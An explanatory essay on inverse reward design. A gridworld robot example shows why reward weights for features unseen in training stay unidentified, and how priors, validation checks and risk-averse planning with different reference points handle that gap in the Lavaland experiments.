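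From noisy choices with a known β, Rob can learn the sizes of the other weights as well as their ratios. If the weights lie on the unit sphere and the others have a combined length of 0.6, the lava weight must be either +0.8 or −0.8, each with probability one half. Rob is then certain that lava matters a great deal but has no idea whether to seek it out or avoid it. He learns this indirectly, from a limit set by a convention about length. Gustafson's epidemiological examples also involve indirect learning from limits on the possible values, but those limits follow from the problem itself, since error rates and population shares have to lie between 0 and 1.

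### Learners that return a single answer

Many learners return one set of weights and no distribution. A common method is gradient descent, which starts from some initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that makes the observed choices more probable. For the choice formula, that direction is

β × (φ(c) − average of φ(c′))

where c is the option the person chose and the average weights each option by its current probability. This is a combination of feature differences, so it lies in the difference span, and no step can move the weights along an unconstrained direction. If random initialisation set lava to 0.3, the finished reward has lava at 0.3. A second run from a different random start may end with −0.3 and behave identically in training. Optimisers that rescale each coordinate separately can drift along a direction that mixes features, but a column of zeros never produces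 an update.

Engineers often add a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weight vector, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step. The data counteract this pull on the grass weight but not on the lava weight. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.05 times the squared length, each step multiplies the lava weight by 0.99, and 500 steps reduce it from 0.3 to 0.002. Minimising the penalised loss gives the peak of the posterior under a normal prior centred on zero, so for lava it recovers the prior mean but not the variance. Alice's proxy also gives lava a weight of zero, and IRD was meant to prevent that zero from being taken literally.

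Other selection rules have much the same effect. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* notes that there is no general consensus on which reward to choose from those that fit the demonstrations. Linear-programming and maximum-margin methods, for example, choose the reward that gives the demonstrated policy the largest margin over the next-best policy. If the method also limits the length of the weight vector, any weight on lava uses up part of that limit without widening the margin, so the method sets the lava weight to zero.

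A method that returns many rewards can have the same fault. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) study how to combine two conflicting reward functions. They point out that when a robot moves to a new environment, the distribution over rewards must contain the true reward, not only rewards that match it in training. Their method simulates mixtures of the behaviour the two input rewards produce, fits the single best reward to each mixture, and collects the results. Each sample is therefore a single answer of the kind just described. If the fits all start from a lava weight of zero, or use a prior peaked there, every sample gives lava a weight of zero and the collection shows no uncertainty about it.

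One of the simpler methods that Krasheninnikov and colleagues use for comparison makes a different mistake. It assumes a flat prior and treats the two input rewards as measurements of the true weights, each with normal noise of variance 1. When both proxies give lava a weight of 0, the method counts the zeros as two measurements of that weight and produces a posterior with mean 0 and variance one half.

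To sample the weights correctly, the engineer draws the constrained part from its posterior by any method that works, then draws the unconstrained part from its prior conditional on the constrained part. If the weights have independent standard normal priors, the second step means drawing a random normal vector, keeping only its component in the null space, and adding that to the constrained sample. Running a general-purpose sampler on all the weights together should eventually give the same result, though Gustafson found that his sampler moved through such posteriors less freely than he wanted. Florens and Simoni nevertheless recommend keeping the redundant parameters, because in their latent-variable models samplers explored the unrestricted model better than a restricted one.

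### Whether to trust a prior that the data cannot correct

Statisticians have argued about this for decades. In 1971 the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley remarked that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach", which San Martín and González (2010) quote as a remarkable example of the controversy and confusion around the subject. Lindley was right in that a proper prior always yields a proper posterior. With a flat prior over all lava weights from minus to plus infinity, the posterior's total probability would be infinite, so it would not be a valid distribution. For this reason, *Problematic Posteriors*, a page in the manual for the Bayesian statistics program Stan, recommends proper priors when adding a constant to the parameters leaves the likelihood unchanged. But a proper prior only guarantees that the posterior exists, and Rob also needs it to be roughly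 right about lava.

Gustafson tested how well a rough prior works. In his first case, researchers use two imperfect tests to estimate the share of a population exposed to some hazard. The data can determine only three combinations of the five unknowns (the share exposed and two error rates for each test). He used a prior that treats the tests as fairly good but imperfect, and simulated 200 data sets of 2,000 people from each of two populations. He also tried an identifiable model with flat priors, which splits each population into two groups with different exposure.

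| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the share exposed, rough prior | 0.019 | 0.076 |
| Typical error, identifiable model with flat priors | 0.064 | 0.133 |
| How often the 80% interval held the truth, rough prior | 100% | 4% |
| How often the 80% interval held the truth, identifiable model | 93% | 23% |

Gustafson concludes that a reasonable prior mattered more here than identifiability, and the errors support this. But the same prior produced intervals that always contained the true value in one population and almost never in the other, and more data of the same kind would not have told a researcher which case she was in. Unlike Rob, his researchers also knew something about the tests beforehand and had data that narrowed the range of possible answers. Rob's data leave every lava weight possible.

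Gustafson's later paper, *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (2011), examines whether the shape of the posterior over the values that fit the data is useful. One example is a medical trial in which some patients ignore their assigned treatment, so that even unlimited data can only narrow the average effect to an interval. The Bayesian posterior was typically about 12% higher at the true effect than a uniform distribution over that interval. But Gustafson drew the true effects from the same prior he used to compute the posterior, and he acknowledges that using a prior helps when the evaluation averages over that prior. The result supports using a prior one has good reason to believe, but it is not evidence for a prior chosen for convenience.

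Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, show that in large samples the Bayesian range of most probable values leaves out part of the estimated set of values that fit the data, while frequentist confidence sets extend beyond the edges of that set. The difference is extreme for the lava weight, because every real number fits the data. A standard normal prior gives a 95% range from −1.96 to 1.96, which excludes the true value of −50 and nearly all the other values that fit. With no limits on the weight, a frequentist confidence set would have to include the whole real line.

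The best argument for an informative prior is that Rob has to act on some belief about lava, and people often know things the training data don't contain. An engineer who knows that lava destroys robots should put that into the prior. She might also take a prior from a pretrained model, as discussed in the section on learned features. Sparse priors, which favour rewards with few nonzero weights or few changes, rest on a more general argument. *Efficient Reward Identification* looks for the reward that changes least often over time, or needs the fewest features, on the grounds that real tasks tend to have simple rewards and that simple rewards are easier to interpret. In its gridworld tests, the resulting rewards also transferred better than those of existing methods.

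That argument is sound for features whose weights the training behaviour could have revealed. If Alice had cared about dirt, her choices would have shown it, so it is reasonable to infer a weight of zero. The argument fails for lava, because a reward with a large lava penalty explains her choices exactly as well as one without. Sparsity then sets the weight to zero only because zero is simpler, which has nothing to do with whether lava damages the robot. Florens and Simoni make a related criticism. They find that, in models with a fixed number of parameters, a prior can identify an unidentified parameter only by putting all its probability on one value, and they call the result completely artificial.

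Someone who thinks that most unseen features are harmless can compromise by using a prior that gives some probability to a restriction holding exactly and spreads the rest over its violations. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) discusses such priors. For lava, an engineer might put 90% on a weight of exactly zero and 10% on a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50. The probability that lava is worth less than −4 is then 4.7%, whatever Alice does in training. Because the 10% is stated, a colleague who thinks it is too low can object to it more easily than if the program printed a lava weight of 0.00 in the same column as the grass weight.

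## Why more data from the same environments does not help

More data from the same environments won't correct Rob's lava weight, even though larger data sets improve most estimates. A small calculation shows which weights benefit from more data and which don't.

Suppose Alice rates pairs of paths instead of choosing between them. Each rating is the true reward difference plus normal noise with variance 1. Rob starts with independent standard normal priors on the grass and lava weights. The two paths in every pair differ by one grass cell. The inverse of each weight's variance starts at 1 and increases with each rating by the square of that feature's difference. After N ratings, the grass weight has variance 1/(1 + N). The lava difference is always 0, so the lava weight's variance stays at 1. The last column of the table is for a different training map, where 1% of the pairs differ only by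 one lava cell.

| Ratings | Grass | Lava, never differs | Lava, differs in 1% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 1 | 1 (usually no such pair yet) |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.091 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0099 |

A rarely varying feature needs a hundred times as much data as grass, but the data do arrive. The same column describes a feature that differs in every pair by only 0.1, since 0.1² is 0.01. And the first informative rating can matter a great deal. If lava's true weight is −50, that rating will come out near −50 and move the mean from 0 to about −25, at which Rob already prefers the detour H to the lava path J. (The variance of 0.5 is then far too small, with the truth 35 standard deviations away. In this model the variance depends only on which pairs Alice rated, and her answers don't affect it.)

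The two cases are hard to tell apart in a small data set. If 1% of pairs had a lava difference, more than a third of samples of 100 pairs would still contain none. After seeing 300 pairs without a lava difference, an engineer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of pairs have one. The planning check described earlier can tell the cases apart without any ratings, by searching the training map for the paths with the most and the least lava. If those amounts differ, more data from that map will eventually help.

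### A theorem about two environments

Larian and colleagues prove that no amount of feedback from the same environment solves the problem. Their Theorem 1 concerns two environments with finitely many states and actions, the same features and the same true weights w*. The teacher makes no mistakes and answers every question that can be asked in either environment. If some feature difference available in the second environment lies outside the difference span of the first, then at least one weight vector other than w* is consistent with every answer from the first environment but not with every answer from the second.

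The proof constructs a weight vector that preserves every training preference but reverses one on a new map. In the running example, the true weights are −3 for grass, −1 for dirt, 10 for the target and −50 for lava. Training uses paths D, E, F and G, and the second map offers H and J. The feature difference between H and J lies outside the training span only along the lava direction. Adding any multiple of that direction to the true weights changes no training preference, because no two training paths differ in lava. Under the true weights, H beats J by 46 points, and each point added to the lava weight reduces that lead by one. Adding 47 raises the lava weight to −3, and J wins by a point. In general, the multiple must exceed the true margin divided by the amount the margin shrinks per unit added along the new direction. If the weights have no limits, a large enough multiple always exists.

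That last condition matters in practice, because an engineer who knows that lava is worth −10 or less has ruled out every reward that ranks J above H. The theorem then does not apply to her case.

The theorem is harder to defend when the true reward produces a tie along the new direction, because the result then depends on whether ties count as comparisons. Suppose lava were worth −4, so that H and J tie at 3 points each, and the second map had no other paths. The proof includes ties, so a learned reward has to reproduce this one exactly. Any change to the lava weight would break the tie, so the theorem holds. But Larian and colleagues define the information from comparisons using only pairs in which one trajectory is strictly better. Under that definition, the theorem fails because the second map adds no information and so rules out no reward that fits the first.

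However, the theorem fails under the strict definition only if the teacher is indifferent between all paths on the second map, in which case the robot can't choose a bad one. If the map also has a path K, which crosses nine dirt cells and reaches the target for a total of 1 point, Alice strictly prefers J to K. With dirt at −1, this preference implies a lava weight of −6 or higher. A weight of −10 fits the training map but contradicts the preference, so the theorem holds again. The same argument works for any path that differs in value from a tied pair. It gives two strict comparisons, one with each tied path, and subtracting one from the other recovers the difference between the tied paths.

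A more serious limitation is that the theorem is about rankings, not decisions. Its span includes differences between trajectories with different starting states. For example, the theorem applies to a map where every path from one starting cell crosses exactly one lava cell and every path from another crosses none. With a wrong lava weight, the two starts would be ranked incorrectly, but Rob doesn't choose where he starts, so the error never changes his route. An engineer can find out whether an unconstrained direction can do damage by comparing only paths that Rob could choose between.

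### A missing direction or a wider set

Larian and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two gridworlds of white and grey cells that have the same true reward but different layouts. For each gridworld, they compute the set of all rewards consistent with all the optimal demonstrations. The first gridworld's set lies strictly inside the second's, which they attribute to the gridworlds' different difference spans.

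The example shows a wider set of feasible rewards in the second gridworld, but the nesting doesn't establish that any direction of the reward is unconstrained there. With two features, an unconstrained direction would put all of that gridworld's feature differences on a single line, so some reward and its exact opposite would both fit the demonstrations. The paper reports no such pair of rewards and no rank for the feature differences. The 200 random layouts it uses to support the example also show only a wider set of feasible rewards.

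The set of reward weights that fit Alice's choices can be wider on one map than on another even when no direction is missing. If dirt has a weight of −1, her choice of D over E implies that grass has a weight of −2 or lower, and her choice of A over B implies −2.5 or lower. A grass weight of −2.2 fits the first choice but not the second. Grass and dirt vary on both maps, though, and adding one longer dirt path to each would give both maps the full two-dimensional span.

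An engineer should know which kind of uncertainty remains before deciding what to do next. If Alice makes mistakes at a known rate, more choices between D and E will narrow down the grass weight, but they won't narrow down the reward along a direction in which the training features never vary.

### Ambiguity that survives infinite data

So far the reward has been a weighted sum of a few features, but Skalse and colleagues have a framework for rewards of any form. They describe a data source as a function f that takes a reward and returns everything an infinite amount of data would reveal, such as the exact probability of every choice Alice could make. The invariance partition of f puts two rewards in the same group if f returns the same result for both. With infinite data, the learner can identify the group that contains the true reward, but it cannot distinguish between the rewards in that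 group.

The use of a reward is a function too. Let g take a reward and return the best path on some map. The data are good enough for this use if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for all rewards R₁ and R₂. Rewards with lava at −50, 0 and +50 share a group under any data from the lava-free training map. If g returns the best path on that same map, they also share a value of g, and the ambiguity is harmless. If g returns the best path on the map with H and J, they don't.

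Anything computed from the output of f is therefore at least as ambiguous as f. A better algorithm or a larger network cannot recover the lava weight from these data, and neither can turning the demonstrations into comparisons. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each can separate rewards that the other cannot. But they find that most sources leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, and suggest gathering data from several environments.

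A reward function can assign a separate number to every transition, meaning a state, an action and the state that follows. S′-redistribution changes these numbers while keeping the expected reward of every action in every state the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two cells with equal probability, S′-redistribution can add 5 to the reward for one and subtract 5 from the reward for the other. A transition that cannot happen, such as a step onto lava on a map without lava, has probability zero and contributes nothing to any expectation, so S′-redistribution can change its reward to any value. Demonstrations cannot reveal such a change, whether the expert is perfect or makes mistakes according to either of the two standard noise models.

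If the training map has lava and an optimal expert walks around it, Rob can learn something about lava's weight even though a log of her runs would contain no lava. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards in places she could have reached but never visited can vary greatly, but not arbitrarily, because a learned reward must not make going there more attractive than what she did. Whether Rob can learn about a feature's weight therefore depends on whether the feature varies among the paths she could have taken, which a log of the paths she chose doesn't show.

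### When only the dynamics change

Skalse and colleagues prove that a slight change in how actions work can cause the same trouble as a new object like lava. For any reward R₁, any transition probabilities in training and in deployment, and any target value for each state and action, some reward R₂ gives every action the same expected reward as R₁ in training. In deployment, R₂ gives an expected reward equal to the target value for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

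Suppose an action takes Rob left or right with probability 50% each, and the true reward for both outcomes is 0. A reward of +5,000 for left and −5,000 for right has the same average, so no demonstration can rule it out. If the probabilities in deployment are 51% and 49%, the average of this reward becomes +100, and Rob will seek out the action even though its true reward is still 0.

Skalse and Abate (2024) develop this result as Lemma 114 of *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and illustrate it with a gridworld that has slippery ground in training and firm ground in deployment. On slippery ground, the action "right" moves the robot right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so both average 1. Both functions reverse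 the signs for the corresponding leftward moves, and every action then has the same expected reward under either function on slippery ground. On firm ground there are no diagonal moves, so the robot goes right under the first function and left under the second.

The lemma implies that if the transition probabilities in training and deployment differ for even one action, data that cannot detect redistribution do not guarantee an optimal policy in deployment. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how differently two rewards rank policies, the worst case among rewards that fit the training data is 1, however small the change in dynamics. Changing the discount factor has the same effect. With a factor of 0.9 per step, adding 900 points to one step and subtracting 1,000 from the next cancels exactly, but with a factor of 0.95 it leaves a loss of 50 points.

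Unlike Theorem 1, these results require that the reward for an action can depend on where the action leads. Skalse and Abate point out that if the reward depends only on the current state and the action, no two rewards differ by redistribution, and their results about changed dynamics no longer apply. They add that this restriction is safe only if the true reward also satisfies it. The lemma also allows rewards of any size, and the smaller the change in the dynamics, the larger the rewards needed to exploit it. If rewards were capped at 100 points per step, the spurious average in the 51–49 example could be at most 2.

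Rob's reward has only four terrain weights, the same on every map, so he is much less exposed to new ambiguities. Slippery ground changes how often he enters each kind of cell, but it creates a new ambiguity only if it produces feature differences outside the training span. This restriction does not apply to a neural network that scores every transition separately.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

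If the feature never varies in deployment either, its weight doesn't matter. Rob can behave perfectly on maps of grass and dirt without knowing anything about lava. The same is true on a map where every route to the target crosses exactly one lava cell, unless he can also stay at home and avoid the lava.

Skalse and Abate show that if a robot stays in its training environment, with the same dynamics and discount rate, and the demonstrator makes mistakes in exactly the way the learner assumes, then every reward that fits unlimited demonstrations ranks all policies as the true reward does. Demonstrations by a perfect expert determine only which policies are best, not how the others rank. This matters because, as Skalse and colleagues note, the learning algorithms used in practice often aren't guaranteed to find the best policy. Error-free comparisons also do not determine the full ranking when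 outcomes are random. If Alice has only put three outcomes in order, Rob cannot tell whether she would prefer getting the middle one for certain or a coin toss between the other two.

Whether the ambiguity is harmless therefore depends on which paths the robot can take in deployment, including paths nobody expects it to take. A planner that searches for the highest reward will consider a lava path if there is one. Skalse and colleagues say that when deployment includes states very different from those in training, the learned reward in those states will mostly depend on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some answers over others that fit the data equally well.

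### Why the usual checks give no warning

Engineers normally judge a learned reward by how well it predicts choices, first on the training data and then on held-out choices. Suppose three learned rewards have the correct weights for grass, dirt and the target, and differ only in their weight for lava.

| Learned lava weight | Predicted chance of D over E | Path taken on the later map | True reward earned |
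|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 88% | H | 3 |
| 0 | 88% | J | −43 |
| +50 | 88% | J | −43 |

Choices from the training map, including held-out ones, involve only differences in the training span, so the three rewards give identical predictions and have the same training losses, validation losses and accuracies. Letting Rob drive on the training map wouldn't distinguish them either, since he would take path D under all three. Validation also can't determine the right prior for lava. The penalty strength that best predicts held-out choices is the one that works best for grass and dirt, and the same strength is applied to the lava weight.

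People usually defend validation on the grounds that training and deployment cases come from the same distribution. Larian and colleagues rely on this assumption when they use performance on training environments as a proxy for performance on unseen ones. The assumption is reasonable for new arrangements of grass and dirt, but a deployment map with lava violates it. Holding out whole maps instead of individual choices helps only if some of the held-out maps have lava.

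Validation can in principle detect a wrong weight on a feature that rarely varies, but the error may barely change the average loss. Suppose the learned lava weight is 0, and a test set has 99 choices like D against E and one like H against J. The learned reward gives Alice's choice of H a probability of just 1.8%. Yet the average loss (the mean negative logarithm of the probability given to each choice) rises only from about 0.37 to 0.40, well within the random variation of a test set of that size. An engineer who sorts the test cases by loss, or averages the loss separately for each feature that differs, is much more likely to notice the error.

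The entropy of a reward posterior measures the total uncertainty about all the weights. Four independent standard normal weights have an entropy of 5.7 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). If Alice supplies 1,000 ratings for each of grass, dirt and the target, the entropy falls to −4.7 nats, and doubling the ratings removes about one more nat, but the lava weight still contributes the same 1.4 nats. Because the entropy of a continuous distribution has no lower limit, the total keeps falling as ratings are added and never levels off in a way that would indicate a weight the data has not constrained.

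Larian and colleagues measure ambiguity by the volume of the set of feasible rewards, and this measure has a similar weakness. For example, with three features and weight vectors no longer than one, the feasible set could be a wedge whose edge runs along the lava axis. Narrowing the wedge from 90 degrees to 1 degree cuts the volume by a factor of 90, but the lava weight can still be anything from −1 to 1. The largest posterior variance in any direction, with the weights on comparable scales, is a better number to monitor. In the rating example, it stays at 1 throughout.

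## Planning with an unconstrained weight: the Lavaland experiments

A large variance on the lava weight doesn't protect Rob by itself, because whether it changes his path depends on how he plans.

Suppose a new map offers two routes to the target. The short path crosses four dirt cells and two lava cells, and the long path crosses ten dirt cells. The target is worth 1 and each dirt cell costs 0.1. These are the earlier weights divided by ten, so lava's true weight is now −5. Rob knows the weights on dirt and the target, but his belief about the lava weight ℓ is still a standard normal prior. The paths are worth

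short: 1 − 0.4 + 2ℓ = 0.6 + 2ℓ

long: 1 − 1 = 0

If Rob maximises expected reward, he uses the mean of ℓ, which is 0. He expects 0.6 from the short path and 0 from the long one, so he drives over the lava and actually earns −9.4. The variance of ℓ has no effect because the reward is linear in the weights, so the expected reward depends only on their means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for expected reward is the same as planning with the posterior mean.

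They use risk-averse planning instead. Rob draws a set of weight vectors from the posterior, scores each trajectory by the lowest reward that any of them gives it, and takes the trajectory with the highest score. In the example, he avoids the lava if at least one sample puts ℓ below −0.3. A single draw from a standard normal misses that range 62% of the time, so ten draws all miss it about 0.8% of the time.

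| Samples | Chance that Rob takes the lava | Average of the lowest sample | Dirt cells he would cross to avoid one lava cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% | −0.85 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.8% | −1.54 | 15 |
| 100 | negligible | −2.51 | 25 |
| 1,000 | negligible | −3.24 | 32 |

The number of samples determines how cautious Rob is. A normal distribution has no lower limit, so with unlimited samples he would refuse to cross lava for any reward, however large.

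Rob's caution also depends on the width of the prior, because a worst-case planner can avoid only the disasters that its prior makes likely enough to sample. Suppose the engineer multiplies the rewards by ten, with the target at 10 and dirt at −1, but leaves the lava prior at a standard normal. Rob now needs a sample below −3 to avoid the lava, and there is a 98.7% chance that none of his ten draws is that low.

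### Four versions of Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this kind of planning in four conditions. Lava covered 5% of the test maps and none of the training maps. The map generator favoured layouts in which neighbouring cells match, so terrain tended to come in patches. It also penalised departures from the target proportions, to keep the amount of lava similar across test maps.

| Condition | What Rob senses at a lava cell | How the researchers chose the proxy |
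|---|---|---|
| Unseen lava | a lava indicator that read zero throughout training | at random |
| Two sensors | "grass" from one sensor, "target" from the other | at random |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers with their own distribution | a linear function fitted to the 50 numbers |
| Classifier outputs | one of the labels dirt, grass and target | fixed values for the three labels |

The first condition is the running example, and the second uses the pair of sensors described earlier. In the second, a proxy may put all the target's weight on the sensor that reads lava as a target. A robot that follows this proxy literally will drive to a lava cell if one is closer than the real target. Putting the same weight on the other sensor, which reads lava as grass, would have produced the same training behaviour. The samples therefore assign these cells different rewards, and the worst-case planner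 prefers a cell that both sensors read as a target.

The last two conditions remove the indicators. The average and spread of the 50 numbers Rob observes depend on the terrain type. Alice wants to give the target a value of +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2. In the raw-observation condition, the researchers fitted a linear regression to 1,000 samples from the three training terrains to predict these values from the 50 numbers. In the classifier condition, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and used the three values as weights on its labels.

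The lava direction may not be strictly unconstrained here. If the observations are noisy in all 50 dimensions, the training cells differ a little in every direction, including the one that separates lava from the rest. No direction would then count as unconstrained under the rank test, though the data would constrain the lava direction only weakly.

The experiment compared a robot that optimised the proxy literally with robots that computed the IRD posterior and planned for the worst case. The IRD robots used either the sampled or the maximum-entropy approximation of the normalising constant. The researchers measured the share of runs in which each robot touched at least one lava cell.

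### Results, and why the classifier made things worse

The paper shows the results in bar charts, with scales up to 40% for the first two conditions and 80% for the last two. The IRD robots avoided unseen lava, and with two sensors they drove onto the deceptive cells less often than the literal robot did. The results with raw observations were similar to those with indicators, although no feature identified lava. The paper doesn't conclude that either approximation of the normalising constant is better.

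The classifier condition was much harder for every method. The literal robot struggles because the classifier has no label for lava and has to assign it another one. If each lava cell independently has a one-in-three chance of being labeled a target, a map with five lava cells has an 87% chance of containing at least one false target. One is enough to mislead the robot if it is closer than the real target. The linear proxy also gives unfamiliar cells arbitrary scores, but the classifier is more likely to give them the full value of a target.

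For the IRD robots, the difficulty is in the inference. They look for linear functions of the raw numbers that would explain how the proxy makes Rob behave. When the proxy is itself a linear function of those numbers, its own weights already explain the behaviour, and the robots only have to find which other weights explain it equally well. A classifier turns the 50 numbers into one of three labels, which is not linear, so the robots must find a linear reward that roughly reproduces the behaviour and work out how uncertain that reward is.

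Even the raw-observation result depends on suitable features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that if Lavaland encoded terrain types as red, green and blue values, a linear reward would probably represent the true reward poorly. Three weights cannot in general give four terrain types four independent values. The posterior would then cover many rewards, none of them right, and planning for the worst of them might not keep Rob off the lava.

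### The minimum per step or per trajectory

The planner can find the worst sample in two ways. It can take the minimum once for the whole trajectory:

choose ξ to maximise min over w of w · φ(ξ)

Or it can take a separate minimum at every step:

choose ξ to maximise the sum over steps of (min over w of w · φ(s))

where s is the state at that step. The second rule is more conservative, because each cell can have a different worst sample. It is also easier to compute. Each state gets a single pessimistic reward, so any ordinary planner will work, whereas the first rule needs a method such as linear programming.

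The two rules agree in the example with one unknown terrain, because the sample that is worst for one lava cell is also worst for the other. They can disagree when a map has several unknown terrains. Suppose a path crosses one lava cell and one mud cell. One sample has lava at −2 and mud at +2, and another has the reverse. Both samples total 0 over the whole path, so the rule that takes the worst sample for the whole path gives 0. The per-step rule takes the worst value for each cell, which is −2, and gives −4.

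In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that taking the minimum at each step was substantially more robust than taking it over the whole trajectory. They suspect this is related to approximating the posterior with a limited set of samples. With a minimum over the whole trajectory, a single sample has to contain a bad value for every terrain type at once. Suppose a map has three unknown terrains with independent standard normal weights. The chance that at least one of ten samples puts all three below −0.3 is only 44%, but the chance that each terrain falls below −0.3 in at least one sample, which is enough for the per-step rule, is 98%.

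The per-step rule can also penalize a path for a risk that the data have already ruled out. Suppose the grass weights of two sensors must add up to −3, and the samples are (−3, 0), (0, −3) and (10, −13). A path crosses one cell that only the first sensor reads as grass and one that only the second does. The path's total reward from these cells is −3 under every sample. The per-step rule takes the lowest value for each cell separately, −3 and −13, for a total of −16. The rule is therefore a reasonable way to compensate for too few samples, but with a good set of samples the trajectory-wide minimum makes better use of what Rob has learned.

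### Why the worst case needs a reference point

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed", and that he took a long time to find out why. Adding a constant to the reward of every trajectory doesn't change the likelihood, so each posterior sample can include an arbitrary constant. The minimum across samples may then depend more on these constants than on the rewards.

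Suppose Rob has two samples. The first gives lava a weight of −2 and has a constant of 0, and the second gives lava a weight of +1 and has a constant of −20. The short path is worth −3.4 under the first and −17.4 under the second, and the long path is worth 0 and −20. The second sample is the worst case for both paths, so the first sample's penalty for lava has no effect on the choice. Rob takes the short path through the lava because −17.4 is higher than −20. As the interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out, expected reward doesn't have this problem, because the constants add the same amount to both paths' averages.

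To remove the constants, the engineer has to choose a reference point and subtract its reward under each sample, so that all the samples agree on its value. This choice greatly affects what Rob does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with two actions, where the engineer subtracts the second action's features from both. The second action then scores zero under every sample, and Rob picks it unless the first is better under every sample.

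To see how this can go wrong, suppose the two paths are the only trajectories on the map and Rob's three samples for lava are −1, 0.2 and 1.1.

| What the engineer subtracts | Worst case, short path | Worst case, long path | Rob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.4 | 0 | long |
| The short path's reward | 0 | −2.8 | short, over the lava |
| The log of the summed exponentials of both rewards | −1.62 | −2.86 | short, over the lava |

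In the second row, the lava path has become the safe option because its value is zero by definition. The detour looks risky because Rob would lose 2.8 points by taking it if lava were worth 1.1.

The last row uses one of three reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested. For each sample wᵢ, they subtract

cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ)) dξ

which makes a trajectory's score the log of its probability under the maximum-entropy model. They describe this loosely as controlling for the total amount of reward available on the map. The log of a sum of exponentials is close to the largest term, so the score is roughly how far a trajectory falls short of the best one under the same weights. Rob then guards against missing something good as much as against hitting something bad. With these two paths and a prior symmetric around zero, he takes the lava more than half the time.

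The other two reference points are the initial state and the training feature counts, which are the average counts Rob would get by following Alice's proxy in training. Neither contains lava, so Rob still takes the long path in the example with either one. They differ when the samples give different weights to something that was always present in training, such as the target.

Suppose the only route to the target crosses ten dirt cells, Rob can also stay where he is, and his samples give the target weights of 0.5, 1 and 3. If the reference is the initial state, staying scores 0 and the trip scores −0.5 in the worst case, so he stays. If the reference is a training run that crosses eight dirt cells and reaches one target, the target's weight cancels for any path that reaches the target, and the trip scores −0.2 under every sample. Staying now scores −2.2 in the worst case, so Rob makes the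 trip.

The reference point therefore determines what Rob does when he is very unsure. If it is the initial state, he tries to stay in place, and if it is the training counts, he tries to do what he did in training. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell said that the engineer has to specify this fallback because the robot can't work it out. Stopping, for example, is a better fallback for a robot in a garden than for a car in the fast lane.

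The training counts performed best in the preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the training and test maps being similar, so Rob could usually still find a path much like those he had taken before. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

### The robot also avoids gold

The main objection to risk-averse planning is that it avoids good things as readily as bad ones. Suppose the two strange cells on the short path are gold worth 5 points each. The short path is then worth 10.6, but Rob still takes the long one, which is worth 0. The gold column was zero throughout training, just as the lava column was, so his posterior is the same in both cases. Driving over the gold wouldn't correct his posterior, because his sensors detect terrain, not what Alice wants.

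Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions, which the next section discusses. Until Alice answers, Rob needs some reason to treat unseen terrain as bad. If it were equally likely to be worth −5 or +5, driving straight across would earn 0.6 on average and the detour would earn 0, so taking the detour would lower Rob's average reward.

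Hadfield-Menell gave a similar example in the interview, in which the unfamiliar terrain might be a magic carpet that carries the robot straight to its goal. Rob's model makes this as plausible as lava. Hadfield-Menell defended risk aversion as a way to allow for catastrophic failures without specifying exactly how likely they are. He also called the paper's Gaussian prior lazy and said that a better one would allow for extreme failures. Filan objected that extreme values on both sides would not help, and Hadfield-Menell agreed that the prior would have to be heavier on the bad side.

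With a prior like that, Rob may not need a worst-case rule. If he believes there is a 7% chance that lava is worth −5 and a 93% chance that it is harmless, its mean weight is −0.35, and he takes the long path just by maximising expected reward. An engineer who can estimate the chance of a disaster would do better to put that estimate in the prior, where she can set it separately for each unseen feature. The worst-case rule is for an engineer who can't make that estimate, and it makes Rob miss out on reward whenever an unseen feature turns out to be good.

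In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) calls the same problem "blindness to success". His gridworld planner used either the per-state minimum reward or the average reward minus a multiple of its variance. In the two-path example, the second rule avoids the lava if the multiple is above 0.3, since each lava cell has a variance of 1. But it can also reject terrain that is certain to be good. If a terrain's reward is equally likely to be any value between 1 and 5, its average is 3 and its variance is 1.33, so with a multiple of 3 the planner scores it at −1. Using the minimum would give it a score of at least 1.

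### What the reviewers missed in the experiments

In the published NIPS reviews of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper, one of the three reviewers recommended acceptance but called the environments toys and wanted to see a real problem in which a person supplies the reward. No human designer took part in the experiments, so they don't test the assumption that people write proxies that work well in training. The researchers drew the proxies at random in the first two conditions and set the values themselves in the other two.

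A second reviewer found the derivation confusing and asked what to do about the prior. The authors clarified the derivation in their reply, and the reviewer raised the score. The question about the prior was a good one because the robot's caution depends so much on it. A third reviewer asked how the researchers had chosen the proxies and what the error bars meant. The published version explains the proxies more clearly, but the chart's caption still doesn't explain the error bars.

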